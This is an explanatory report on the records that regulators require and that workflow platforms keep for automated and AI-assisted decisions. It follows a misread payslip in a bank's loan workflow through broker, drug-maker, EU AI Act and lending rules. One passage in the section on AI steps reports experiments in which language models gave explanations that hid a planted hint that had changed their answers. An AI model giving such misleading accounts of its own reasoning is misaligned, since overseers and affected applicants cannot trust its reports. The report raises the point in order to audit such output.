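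The loan bank could protect its reviewers while still holding them accountable. It could promise not to discipline an officer for missing an error in good faith, let any officer pause the queue when something looks wrong, and report every missed error to the head of consumer lending as a possible design fault. It would also have to keep a copy of what the officer's screen showed at the time. If the lending system stores only the officer's name and the word "declined", the officer cannot show that the payslip never appeared on the screen.

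## What records regulators require

None of the main record rules expressly requires a bank to keep a copy of what a reviewer's screen showed. Most of these rules are older than the AI steps in the loan workflow and concern documents such as orders, letters, batch records and loan applications. A firm has to work out which data from an automated run counts as part of one of those documents, how long to keep it and in what form.

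### Brokers: Rule 17a-4

American brokers have some of the most detailed rules. SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make. Rule 17a-4, whose text is in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, governs how long and in what form the broker keeps them. The main periods are:

- six years for the daily record of trades and the ledgers;
- six years after an account closes for documents on its terms;
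- three years for order tickets, and for letters, emails and internal messages about the business, including any approvals of them;
- three years after a compliance or supervisory manual goes out of use;
- eighteen months for reports that look for unusual activity in customer accounts.

Rule 17a-3 requires each order ticket to identify the employee responsible for the account and any other person who entered or accepted the order for the customer. If the customer entered the order on an electronic system, a note of that is enough. The rule doesn't provide for a similar note when a bot enters the order, so a broker that uses a bot like the one in step 5 to key customers' orders into a trading system has to decide whom to name as the person who entered them.

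Until the SEC changed Rule 17a-4 in 2022, brokers had to store electronic records so that nobody could overwrite or erase them. The amendments, in the Federal Register (2022), added an alternative. If a clerk corrects an order from 1,000 shares to 100, unalterable storage keeps the original record and adds a new one for the correction. Under the alternative, the clerk can change the original record, but the system must keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The trail must identify the individual who acted, "if applicable", and include any other information needed to re-create the original.

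If a bot makes the correction overnight, there may be no individual to identify. The broker might then meet that requirement with the field left blank, but it would still have to show that the record is authentic and reliable. It is safer to record the bot's machine account and the run's reference number. If the bot enters the wrong quantity, either kind of storage will preserve the mistake.

The storage system must also automatically check that it stores records completely and accurately, have a backup or similar protection, and export records in a form that people can read and software can use. The SEC, FINRA and state securities regulators can demand any stored record immediately. A senior manager or an outside party must sign an undertaking to supply the records if the firm does not.

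A broker that keeps records on a vendor's servers remains responsible for them, and the vendor must normally file its own undertaking with the SEC. This can be an obstacle for a firm that builds workflows on a vendor's cloud platform. According to *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, a letter from SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association, some cloud providers refuse to give the undertaking. SIFMA wants the SEC to drop the requirement.

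The provision on unusual-activity reports is especially useful for automation because it covers software changes. A broker need not store these reports if it can reproduce them on request. If a system change prevents it from reproducing a report in the original format, the broker can run the old data through the new system but must explain each change that affected the result. If it cannot reproduce the report at all, it must supply the parameters used to generate it. A broker that uses a language model to write these reports should store them, since the same data may produce different text next time.

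### Is a prompt a business record?

Rule 17a-4 covers communications that relate to the broker's "business as such". The phrase has been in the rule since 1961, and the SEC has never defined it, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. Since 2022, the SEC and FINRA have imposed more than $1.1 billion in penalties on firms that failed to keep business messages sent outside approved channels.

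An email that a language model drafts and the firm sends to a customer is plainly a communication, but it is less clear whether the prompt that produced it is one. An employee who asks a chatbot to summarise a public report has probably not created a record that the firm must keep, but a prompt containing a customer's instructions might be the only written evidence of them.

PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers said in July that neither the SEC nor FINRA had set retention rules specific to AI. The panel said existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

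The duty to keep records of communications may become narrower. *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (ThinkAdvisor, 2026) reported in July that the SEC had put two record-keeping proposals on its October agenda, one of which would clarify or remove the "business as such" test for brokers. *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reported on 30 November that the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose lighter duties for investment advisers. There was no sign of the brokers' proposal by then, so the old wording still applies.

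### What FINRA adds

Under FINRA's Rule 4511, a broker must keep the records that FINRA's rules require in a format that meets Rule 17a-4, and for at least six years if no other period applies. When a supervisor reviews correspondence, FINRA's supervision rule, Rule 3110, requires a record of the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. FINRA says that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review".

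That standard is closer to what the loan bank needs than anything in Rule 17a-4, although it covers messages rather than decisions. A log showing that an officer opened the payslip would not meet it, and the bank would also want to know what the officer concluded from the payslip.

Rule 3110 also requires a firm's records to show who prepared an outgoing letter. A broker would naturally name the employee when a language model drafts the letter and an employee sends it, but would have nobody to name if the workflow sends the letter by itself, as step 6 may do.

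In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) suggests that firms monitor generative AI prompts, responses and outputs. This may include storing prompt and output logs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors or bias. The report, published in December 2025, was still the latest edition in early December 2026. It creates no new legal requirements, so a broker without a prompt log has not broken a rule for that reason alone.

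A version log would be worth keeping anyway. If the payslip reader's vendor admitted in June that a version released in March had been misreading bonuses, a bank with a version log could find the affected applications with a single search instead of rechecking all of the roughly 30,000 applications since March.

Because an agent's reasoning is hard to trace, FINRA also suggests that firms consider how to track its actions and decisions. The older rules help only with the final action. Suppose an agent at a broker consults six sources, drafts three orders, discards two and places one. The order ticket covers the order it placed, but nothing in Rule 17a-3 clearly covers the two discarded orders or the source that changed the agent's decision. An investigator would probably want to see those first.

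### Medicines: Part 11 and Annex 11

The FDA's rules on electronic records and signatures, in force since 1997, are in Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. Other FDA rules determine which records a drug maker must keep, and Part 11 applies when the firm keeps those records electronically.

The system must generate a secure audit trail that records the date and time of "operator entries and actions" that create, change or delete a record, and a change must not obscure the earlier entry. If a bot copies a raw material's purity from the supplier's certificate as 92.9% and a technician corrects it to 99.2%, an inspector must be able to see both figures. The firm must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record it belongs to, which for batch records is generally until one year after the batch's expiry date.

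An electronic signature under Part 11 must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. It must belong to one individual, and only that individual may use it, so a bot cannot sign. If a script logged in as a supervisor and clicked "approve", the signature would break the rule even if the supervisor had agreed to it.

The FDA's manufacturing rules address automation better than the brokers' rules do. The batch record must normally identify the people who performed and checked each significant step, but if automated equipment performs the step, the record must identify the person who checked it. A similar rule would require the loan bank to name the person who checked each result that step 5 enters.

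In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would generally not take action to enforce Part 11's own requirements on validation, audit trails, retention and copies, as long as firms complied with the underlying record rules. A firm should therefore base its audit trail on a documented assessment of the risk to product quality and record integrity, not on Part 11 alone.

Under the 2011 version of the EU's Annex 11, manufacturers should *consider* building in an audit trail, based on a risk assessment, which is a weaker requirement than Part 11's. Those that have an audit trail should document the reason for each change or deletion and review the trail regularly, which Part 11 does not mention. Under the EU's general rules on documentation, manufacturers keep batch records until one year after the batch expires or five years after its release, whichever is later.

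The European Commission's draft revision of July 2025 would tighten these requirements. The audit trail would record who changed what, when and why, along with the old and new values, and the system would prompt the user for the reason. A bot can fill in the reason field, but it would enter the same text every time unless its builder scripted it to record what triggered each change.

In April 2026 the group revising Annex 11 had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to examine them in detail, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. GMP Publishing's *EMA*, a summary of the European Medicines Agency's work plan, gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for Annex 11, the new Annex 22 on AI and the chapter on documentation. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still called Annex 22 a draft in November. Manufacturers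 should follow the 2011 version of Annex 11 until a new one takes effect.

Makers of veterinary medicines already have firmer rules. Since 16 July 2026 they have had to follow an EU regulation with its own annex on computerised systems and data integrity, as Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains. The regulation makes what was guidance ("should") directly binding law ("shall").

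### Logs under the EU AI Act and DORA

Of these laws, only the AI Act requires logging because a system is AI. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of credit-scoring systems must work out for themselves which events to log. A sensible log for step 3 would contain the time, the model version, the inputs and the score.

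Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep whichever of these logs are under their control. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. These requirements apply to step 3 only from December 2027.

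Banks, insurers and other financial institutions that are subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. The loan bank, which both built and uses its risk model, would therefore add the logs to its lending files. This saves the bank from running two archives, but it must work out the retention period from laws that were not written with model logs in mind. Keeping the logs as long as the loan file avoids most of this difficulty.

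An EU bank's scripted bot falls outside the AI Act, but DORA's detailed rules cover it. Financial firms must log events such as system access, changes and operations. They must also protect the logs from tampering, detect logging failures and synchronise their clocks. Each firm sets its own retention period, based partly on the logs' purpose. The logs record the bot's logins and releases, but they do not have to show why a particular applicant got a loan.

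### Lending records

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify a declined applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Saying that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score is not specific enough.

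For 25 months after notifying the applicant of its decision, the lender must keep the application, any other written or recorded information used to evaluate it, and copies of the notice and the reasons. The period for most business loans is 12 months. These duties cover approvals as well as refusals. If the lender learns it is under investigation, it must keep the records until the matter is over.

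Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that enters items from a written application into a computer, and decides mechanically on those items alone, may keep just the information it entered. If the loan bank were American, it could argue that it needs to keep only the figure of 4,200 and not the payslip photograph showing 2,400. That is debatable, since the payslip reader used the photograph itself. The allowance dates from a time when a clerk typed in the figures, and relying on it here to discard the photograph would destroy the only evidence of the error.

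The 25-month retention period is also short, because an applicant can sue for credit discrimination up to five years after the violation. A lender that deletes its files on schedule may have to defend a decision it can no longer explain.

In the EU, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to document and keep their procedures for assessing creditworthiness and the information behind each assessment. It doesn't set a retention period, so national law and the lender's judgement determine how long lenders keep these records.

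### The rules side by side

| Rule | Scope | Content | Retention | Who may demand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | US brokers | Trades, orders, communications, procedures | Mostly three or six years | SEC, FINRA, state securities regulators |
| FINRA Rules 3110 and 4511 | FINRA's member brokers | Evidence of supervision and other records under FINRA's rules | Six years if no other period applies | FINRA, SEC |
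| 21 CFR Part 11 | Electronic records that FDA rules require | Audit trail, signatures | As long as the underlying record | FDA |
| EU GMP Annex 11 (2011) | Computerised systems in making medicines | Changes and deletions, with reasons, depending on risk | Same as the batch record: one year after expiry or five after release, whichever is later | National medicines inspectors |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk AI, including credit scoring from December 2027 | Automatic event logs | At least six months; in financial firms, with their other regulatory documentation | Market surveillance authority, normally the financial supervisor for banks |
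| DORA and its detailed rules | Technology of EU financial firms | Access, changes, operations | Set by the firm | Financial supervisor |
| Regulation B | US lenders | Application, information used, notice and reasons | 25 months for consumers, usually 12 for businesses | Federal banking and consumer agencies |
| Consumer Credit Directive | EU consumer lenders | Assessment procedures and the information used | No EU-wide period | National supervisor |

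Part 11, Annex 11 and DORA apply to a plain bot because it is a computer system or works inside one, and they apply equally to an AI step. The AI Act's logging duties cover only high-risk AI. The duties in the other rules apply to a record regardless of what produced it, so they cover bots and add no special requirements for language models.

The table below shows how the American and European lending rules differ for the misread payslip. The third column assumes that the high-risk system includes only the risk model.

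| Trace of the run | Regulation B | AI Act logs, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the payslip | Arguable | No |
| Income of 4,200 | Yes | Probably, as an input |
| Confidence score of 0.95 | Probably not, since the workflow never used it | No |
| Risk score | Yes | Probably |
| Version of the risk model | Not named | Probably |
| Cut-offs in force that day | Not named | No |
| Letter to the applicant | Yes | No |

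A bank that kept only what the AI Act's logs contain could prove that its risk model received 4,200 and calculated correctly, but not that the figure was wrong. An investigator would need the photograph and the confidence score to see what happened in step 2, and these two items have the weakest legal protection. Both would fit on one ordinary hard drive, since 25 months of payslip photographs at 2 megabytes each come to about 500 gigabytes.

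The Consumer Credit Directive may require an EU bank to keep the photograph from which it extracted an applicant's income, as information behind the credit assessment, but the bank could equally argue that keeping the extracted figure is enough. The safer reading is that it should keep the photograph.

### When the firm also has to delete

In the EU and Britain, data protection law allows a firm to keep personal data only for as long as the purpose of the data requires. People can also ask a firm to erase their data, but the firm can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for legal claims.

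The exception for legal obligations covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, so a German subsidiary of an American broker can't refuse a customer's request on the basis of Rule 17a-4 alone. It would need another justification, such as a possible legal claim or a legitimate interest that outweighs the customer's.

Where a statute sets only a minimum retention period, as the AI Act does with its six months, the firm still has to justify keeping records longer. In a 2021 recommendation on system access logs, the French data protection authority considered six months to a year generally suitable and accepted longer periods where the firm had a specific reason. A bank could satisfy both by keeping routine access logs for a year, keeping the evidence behind individual credit decisions for longer, and recording its reasons.

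Firms usually manage this with a retention schedule, which lists each type of record with its retention period, legal basis and trigger for deletion. For the loan bank, the trigger matters as much as the number of years. If a borrower takes a three-year loan and can sue for six years after it ends, the bank has a good reason to keep the payslip for nine years. It has much less reason to keep a payslip that long for an applicant who withdrew the next day.

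Firms can use unalterable storage and still delete records on time. Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to preserve a record only for its retention period, and modern storage can put a separate expiry date on each file. But if a firm writes everything from a run into one locked file, a payslip in that file stays as long as the record with the longest retention period.

A better design keeps the personal documents apart from the audit trail. The trail contains the applicant's reference number, the times, the versions and a fingerprint of the payslip photograph. The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the file and that changes if anyone alters it. While the bank has the photograph, it can use the fingerprint to prove that the photograph is the original. After the bank deletes the photograph, the trail still shows that a payslip existed and when the bank deleted it. Fingerprints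 of short values, such as an income, must be calculated with a secret key, because otherwise anyone could calculate the codes for every income up to 10,000 and look for a match.

Some firms encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the retention period ends, which makes even copies on locked storage unreadable. This counts as deletion only if no copy of the key survives and the encryption remains secure for as long as the encrypted data exist. A cautious firm would use it only as a fallback for storage it can't erase.

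Copies are the more common problem. The payslip may be in the form's storage, the approval email, the officer's downloads folder, the AI vendor's logs and last month's backup. A retention schedule that covers only the lending system leaves the other copies in place.

If the borrower tells the bank that the income was 2,400, the bank has to correct its current record, because people have a right to accurate data. But overwriting the 4,200 everywhere would make the approval impossible to explain. The ICO accepts that a firm may keep a record of a mistake if the record clearly identifies it as one, and gives the example of a patient whose first diagnosis turned out to be wrong. The bank can show 2,400 in the live file and keep 4,200 in the audit trail, with the date of the correction and the name of the person who made it.

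## What workflow platforms log and what they miss

The bank can keep a wrong income figure in its audit trail only if some system recorded it during the run. Workflow platforms record a lot by default, but vendors designed most of these records for troubleshooting, and many disappear within weeks. The table shows the defaults that Microsoft, UiPath and ServiceNow document.

| Record | What it holds | Default life | How to keep it longer |
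|---|---|---|---|
| Power Automate run history page | Every run of a flow | 28 days | Copy it out by hand |
| Power Automate run table | Times, status, errors, owner | 28 days | Change a setting |
| UiPath job records | Status, times, execution details | 30 days | Up to 180 days, then an archive |
| UiPath robot logs | Each step of a script | 31 days at most | Export |
| ServiceNow execution details | Steps of a flow, but only for test runs | 2 weeks if completed, 6 if failed or cancelled | Possible, but may slow the platform |
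| Power Automate approvals | Request and response | Until an administrator deletes them | Not needed |
| UiPath checkpoint tasks | The completed task | 30 or 180 days | Up to 180 days, then an archive |
| Power Automate edit log | Who created, edited, shared or deleted a flow | 180 days | Up to 10 years with extra licences |
| UiPath audit log | Administrative events and actions on tasks | 2 years, or 5 on Enterprise plans | Export |

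### Runs

Power Automate keeps run history for 28 days by default, although Collab365, a community site for Microsoft users, points out that another Microsoft page gives 30 days. According to Microsoft's *Missing runs or triggers history for a flow*, a firm that wants a longer history has to capture it by hand before it expires. Microsoft suggests that users who can't find an older run should run the flow again. At the loan bank, that would produce a new decision and perhaps a second loan, and it would not recover the old record.

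The two days matter little compared with the legal retention periods. Regulation B's 25 months is about 27 times as long as 28 days, and the six years required of brokers is about 78 times as long. Regulation B also gives a lender 30 days to notify a declined applicant, so the run history could be gone before the applicant receives the letter.

Administrators can keep run records for longer in Dataverse, the database behind Microsoft's low-code products. Microsoft lists fields including the start and end times, the status, any error and the flow's owner. None holds the flow's version or what each block received and returned. For the misread payslip, the record would show a successful run and its length in seconds.

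The Dataverse copy can also be incomplete. It covers only flows in a solution, Microsoft's package for moving apps and flows between environments. It can miss runs when storage is full, when one user's flows run too often, or when the flow's owner lacks permission to read the table. A second table records many of these gaps, but Microsoft warns that it can miss small losses. People with the right permissions can edit the rows, and an administrator can have Dataverse permanently delete them within a minute or two. The bank therefore has a complete history for 28 days and a possibly incomplete one after that. Application Insights, a separate monitoring service, keeps a more detailed and complete record, but an administrator has to set it up.

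The bot in step 5 would be a desktop flow, and Microsoft's *Delete desktop flow run history data* shows administrators how to delete its run history in bulk to save storage.

UiPath's *Process Data Retention Policy* sets the 30-day default for job records (a job is one run of a bot), and their deletion cannot be undone. The analytics product that UiPath sells alongside the orchestrator keeps job and log data for two years by default, according to the forum post *How Does Data Retention Work On Insights Instances Hosted On Automation Cloud*. This is still one month less than the 25 months Regulation B requires.

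ServiceNow records no execution details for live runs unless an administrator turns them on. It also keeps the details of failed runs three times as long as those of completed runs, according to its *Flow execution details retention*, updated in November 2026. This suits someone repairing faults, but the loan bank would need the reverse. The run with the misread payslip raised no exception, so its record would be among the first deleted.

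### Checkpoint decisions

Power Automate creates one record for each approval, one for each person asked to respond and one for each response. Microsoft warns that these records show an approval's current state and can't serve as a history of its changes. If a manager reassigned a request twice, a bank might see only the final assignee. Microsoft does not support editing the records, but editing is evidently possible, because it warns that a modified approval may have an "un-trustworthy state". According to a 2018 reply in the Microsoft forum thread *Introducing "Request sign-off"*, the records last until a database administrator removes them.

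UiPath keeps a checkpoint task separately from the log of what people did with it. By default, it deletes completed tasks after 30 days if they belong to a catalogue, a named group of tasks, and after 180 days if they don't. According to UiPath's *Configuring retention policies*, administrators can choose any period from 1 to 180 days, and can archive the tasks instead of deleting them. UiPath keeps the audit log much longer, and *About logs* describes it as recording when somebody claims, forwards, completes or reopens a task. A year later, a bank on default settings could probably show that an officer completed the task, but not which figures were on the form.

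Vendors can also change what a log contains, so a bank that relies on one should read the vendor's release notes. According to UiPath's *Release Notes Cloud Action Center* (2023), entries on the orchestrator's audit page for assigning, unassigning and deleting tasks stopped containing data in July 2023.

### Edits to the workflow

Power Automate keeps earlier versions of a flow that a builder can open and restore, but only if the flow is in a solution, according to Microsoft's *Drafts and versioning for solution-aware cloud flows*. Builders can't attach a note explaining a change or compare two versions side by side. Exporting a flow doesn't include its version history, so a bank that moves a loan workflow to a new environment has to keep the old environment or lose the history.

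A separate log in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, records who edited or shared a flow, but Microsoft notes that it does not include runs. It keeps entries for only 180 days by default, while ASD, Australia's government cyber security agency, recommends keeping certain types of log for at least seven years. A firm can extend the period, but Microsoft requires the person whose action creates the entry to hold extra licences. The bank would have to buy them for the analyst who edits the flow rather than the auditor who reads the log. The longer period also applies only to new entries.

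Purview doesn't cover desktop flows, so edits to the loan bot appear only in Dataverse's own audit log. Administrators have to switch that log on for the environment, the table and the column. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how it works:

- The default retention period is "Forever" in Microsoft's *Manage Dataverse auditing* but 30 days on a Microsoft page for developers.
- One page lists the Workflow table among those that customers can't audit, while Microsoft elsewhere advises them to switch on auditing for it.

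The bank can settle both points by editing a test flow and looking for the entry and its expiry date.

Even a complete Dataverse log can be misleading because, for fields where users pick from a list, it shows the option's current label by default. If a loan officer chose "Refer" and the bank later renamed that option "Decline", the old entry would read "Decline". Administrators can change this setting, and should do so before the log is needed. They can also delete audit entries by table, by date or for a single record, although Dataverse can log the deletion.

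### One declined application, a year later

Suppose a bank runs its loan workflow on Power Automate with default settings. The payslip reader misreads an applicant's income of 4,200 as 2,400, a loan officer then declines the applicant, and the applicant complains a year later.

| Entry needed | What survives by default | What the bank must add |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip photograph | Nothing, unless the form saved it elsewhere | A stored copy and its fingerprint |
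| Workflow version | Version history, if the flow is in a solution | The version's identifier in each run's record |
| Extracted income and confidence score | Nothing | Both values |
| Version of the payslip reader | Nothing | The vendor's version label |
| Risk model's version, inputs and score | Nothing | All three |
| Cut-offs in force | The numbers, if the builder typed them into the flow | The numbers, or the rule's version |
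| Account that made the entry | The lending system's own record | The case number in that record |
| What the officer saw | The text of the request | A copy of the form and any document shown |
| What the officer decided | The response, its time and any comment | A required reason |
| Letter sent | Perhaps a copy in the sending mailbox | The final text |

The bank could show that a named officer rejected the request at, say, 10:42 on 3 November, but not that the reader had returned 2,400. The text of the request would help the officer by showing that it never included the income.

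The run record doesn't include the workflow version, so an investigator would have to infer it by comparing when the run took place with when the analyst published changes. If the analyst published a change while the application was waiting for the officer, the investigator would also have to find out which version the run continued under.

Other products may discard the evidence sooner. Automation Anywhere, another RPA vendor, by default deletes the original document and the extraction results once the customer downloads the results. At the loan bank, that would happen seconds after the software reads the document.

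The remedy is to keep a decision record in the bank's own database. Oracle's *Understanding Task and Workflow Purging* gives similar advice to users of its low-code platform, which keeps finished tasks for only 7 days by default. The workflow should write to this record after every step, because a single logging step at the end would not run if the workflow failed halfway.

Zhong (2026), in *AI-Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation in the Compliance Technology Field*, proposes storing the data version, rule version, model threshold and a snippet of evidence with every automated approval or rejection. For step 2, the snippet could be the part of the payslip image that the reader used. Anyone who saw it next to the figure of 2,400 would quickly notice the error. The threshold matters because Zhong's system adjusts it during the day, from 0.88 to 0.84 in one example, so the workflow's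 version history would not show which value applied to a given case. These records leave out what the reviewer saw on screen and which account acted. Zhong did not test whether an investigator could reconstruct decisions from them.

*The Orchestration Gap* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces a hypothetical request for prior authorisation, an American health insurer's approval before treatment. A clinic orders a back scan, but the insurer requires six weeks of conservative care first. The software finds only four weeks of physiotherapy on file, blocks the request and prompts staff to either extend the therapy or override the rule. After six weeks it checks again and submits the request. The log records every step with its time and the version of the rule, so if the insurer later required eight weeks, the clinic could prove that it had applied the six-week rule.

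This trace is better than the loan bank's defaults because it includes the question put to staff, but the example omits the reason for their answer. The bank would want that reason whenever someone overrides a rule.

A bank can test its records at little expense. Once a quarter, someone outside the lending department could pick a declined application from a year earlier and try to explain the decision from the records alone.

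### Joining the logs

The evidence for one loan is spread across the form, the workflow platform, the vendor's payslip reader, the lending system and the mailbox, each with its own identifier. Microsoft's Application Insights can link a flow's run to activity in Power Apps and Dataverse through shared identifiers, but these may not reach an old lending system. The bank should therefore create a case number when the applicant submits the form, and every step, including the bot's, should record it and pass it on.

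Without a case number, the investigator has to match entries by time. The bank receives an application every 4.3 minutes on average. If applications arrive at random and the two systems' clocks could differ by up to five minutes in either direction, about 90% of applications would have at least one other within that margin. If the clocks differed by no more than a second, fewer than 1% would.

Clock differences can also make events appear out of order. If the lending system's clock runs three minutes slow, its log may show the bot entering a result before the officer made the decision, which looks like a breach of the approval rule. Time zones cause the same problem, since Purview records times in UTC and a British lending system on local time would be an hour ahead of it all summer. The usual solution is to synchronise all clocks to the same reference and store all times in UTC.

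### Showing that nobody changed the log

Write-once storage, which brokers may use to keep records from being altered, still accepts new files, unlike a read-only folder. UiPath can't archive jobs to a read-only storage bucket, and its instructions suggest that if an administrator makes the archive for checkpoint tasks read-only, the platform goes back to deleting tasks after 30 days. An administrator who locked the archive to protect it could therefore cause the loss of later records.

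A hash chain reveals changes to a log but doesn't prevent them. The software calculates a fingerprint (a hash) for each log entry from the entry and the previous fingerprint. A toy version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the new entry and takes the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes entry 1 to 4,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
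| 1. Income read: 2,400 | 0 × 10 + 2,400 = 2,400 | 72 | 29 |
| 2. Risk score: 18 | 72 × 10 + 18 = 738 | 59 | 17 |
| 3. Decision: 0, for declined | 59 × 10 + 0 = 590 | 8 | 73 |

Suppose someone changes the income to 4,200 to hide the reader's mistake. Entry 1 no longer matches its fingerprint of 72. Changing the fingerprint to 29 makes entry 2 fail the same check, and so on to the end of the chain. Someone with full access to the log could recalculate all three fingerprints, and the log would look consistent. The bank therefore has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere that person can't reach, such as write-once storage or the external auditor's mailbox. If the auditor's copy is 8 and the log now ends in 73, someone has altered the log. Comparing the two fingerprints also exposes a deleted last entry, which can't be detected from the remaining entries alone.

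The toy function is easy to cheat, because an income of 2,497 also gives 72. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found two inputs with the same fingerprint.

Like unalterable storage, a chain preserves the workflow's mistakes along with everything else.

### AI steps

An investigator can rerun steps 3 and 4 of the loan workflow a year later and get the same result, provided the bank kept the inputs and versions. Steps 2 and 6 use generative models, so their results may vary.

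Only the logged output can show what the reader first returned. Even if the bank runs the payslip through the reader 20 more times and gets 4,200 every time, the first reading could have been 2,400. A reader that misreads this payslip 5% of the time would get all 20 right in about 36% of such tests.

The vendor may also have retired the model. The version label then only helps the bank find other applications that the same version handled. If the bank keeps the results of its daily test on 200 payslips, it can still show how often that version made mistakes while it was in service.

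A language model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it gave an answer. The model produces the explanation the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches the calculation behind the answer. In experiments, models have changed their answers because of a hint planted in the question and then given reasons that left out the hint. If an agent declined a loan and explained that the income was too low, the bank could test that explanation by raising the income, keeping everything else the same and running the case repeatedly. This test works only while the same model version is available, so the bank should run it on a sample of cases when the decisions are made.

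UiPath logs the prompts and outputs of AI steps that go through its control layer, including document extraction, along with the model used and its location. Administrators can see these entries for 60 days and export them. They can also stop UiPath from saving prompts and outputs, after which the entries read "Blocked by Policy". A bank that did this could show that it had called a model, but not what the model returned.

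With a full log, the bank can still prove which file the reader received, what it returned and when, and what the later steps did with the figure. That is enough for the complaint, because the photograph shows 4,200 and the log shows 2,400, which means the bank made a mistake whatever happened inside the model. The FSB's June draft suggests compensating controls where a firm can't use a more explainable kind of AI, and I think a complete record of inputs and outputs is one of the more useful ones.

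The log is less helpful when the output is a judgement. If an agent read a year of bank statements and called an applicant "unlikely to repay", the log would contain the statements and that conclusion, but no figure that anyone could check against a document. This is a good reason to keep the credit decision in a model the bank can rerun.

### Cost and privacy

Storing everything on the platform is expensive. Run records in Dataverse use the same paid storage as the firm's business data, and ServiceNow warns that keeping more of them can affect how well flows run. A separate decision record is small. At 20 kilobytes per application, including the letter, 10,000 applications a month take up 5 gigabytes over 25 months. Images of what officers saw in the 1,500 cases reviewed each month, at 300 kilobytes per case, add about 11 gigabytes. Step-by-step bot logs are far bulkier, but the bank can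 let most of them expire after a month or two because they mainly help with repairs. Dataverse allows this split because administrators can set a different retention period for each table (Microsoft, 2025).

The privacy objection is more serious, because a log of every prompt also contains payslips, bank details and whatever else employees pasted into a chat window. Anyone who breaks into the log gets all of this at once. Keeping the documents apart from the log, as described earlier, limits the damage. The bank can also exclude prompts unrelated to a decision, such as a request to shorten an email.

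Reviewers have privacy interests too. A log of what an officer opened and for how long is evidence in a dispute, but it also records that person's working day in detail. The bank should tell officers what it records and who can see it, and use the viewing times to check the process before using them to judge individuals.

A firm can also delete too much. Microsoft's guide to handling requests to delete personal data tells administrators to delete the user's approval history, including the person's responses and comments. If the loan officer had left and made such a request, an administrator who followed the guide would remove the main record of the decision that survives the year by default. The bank should first copy these decisions into its own record and keep them there for as long as an applicant can bring a claim.
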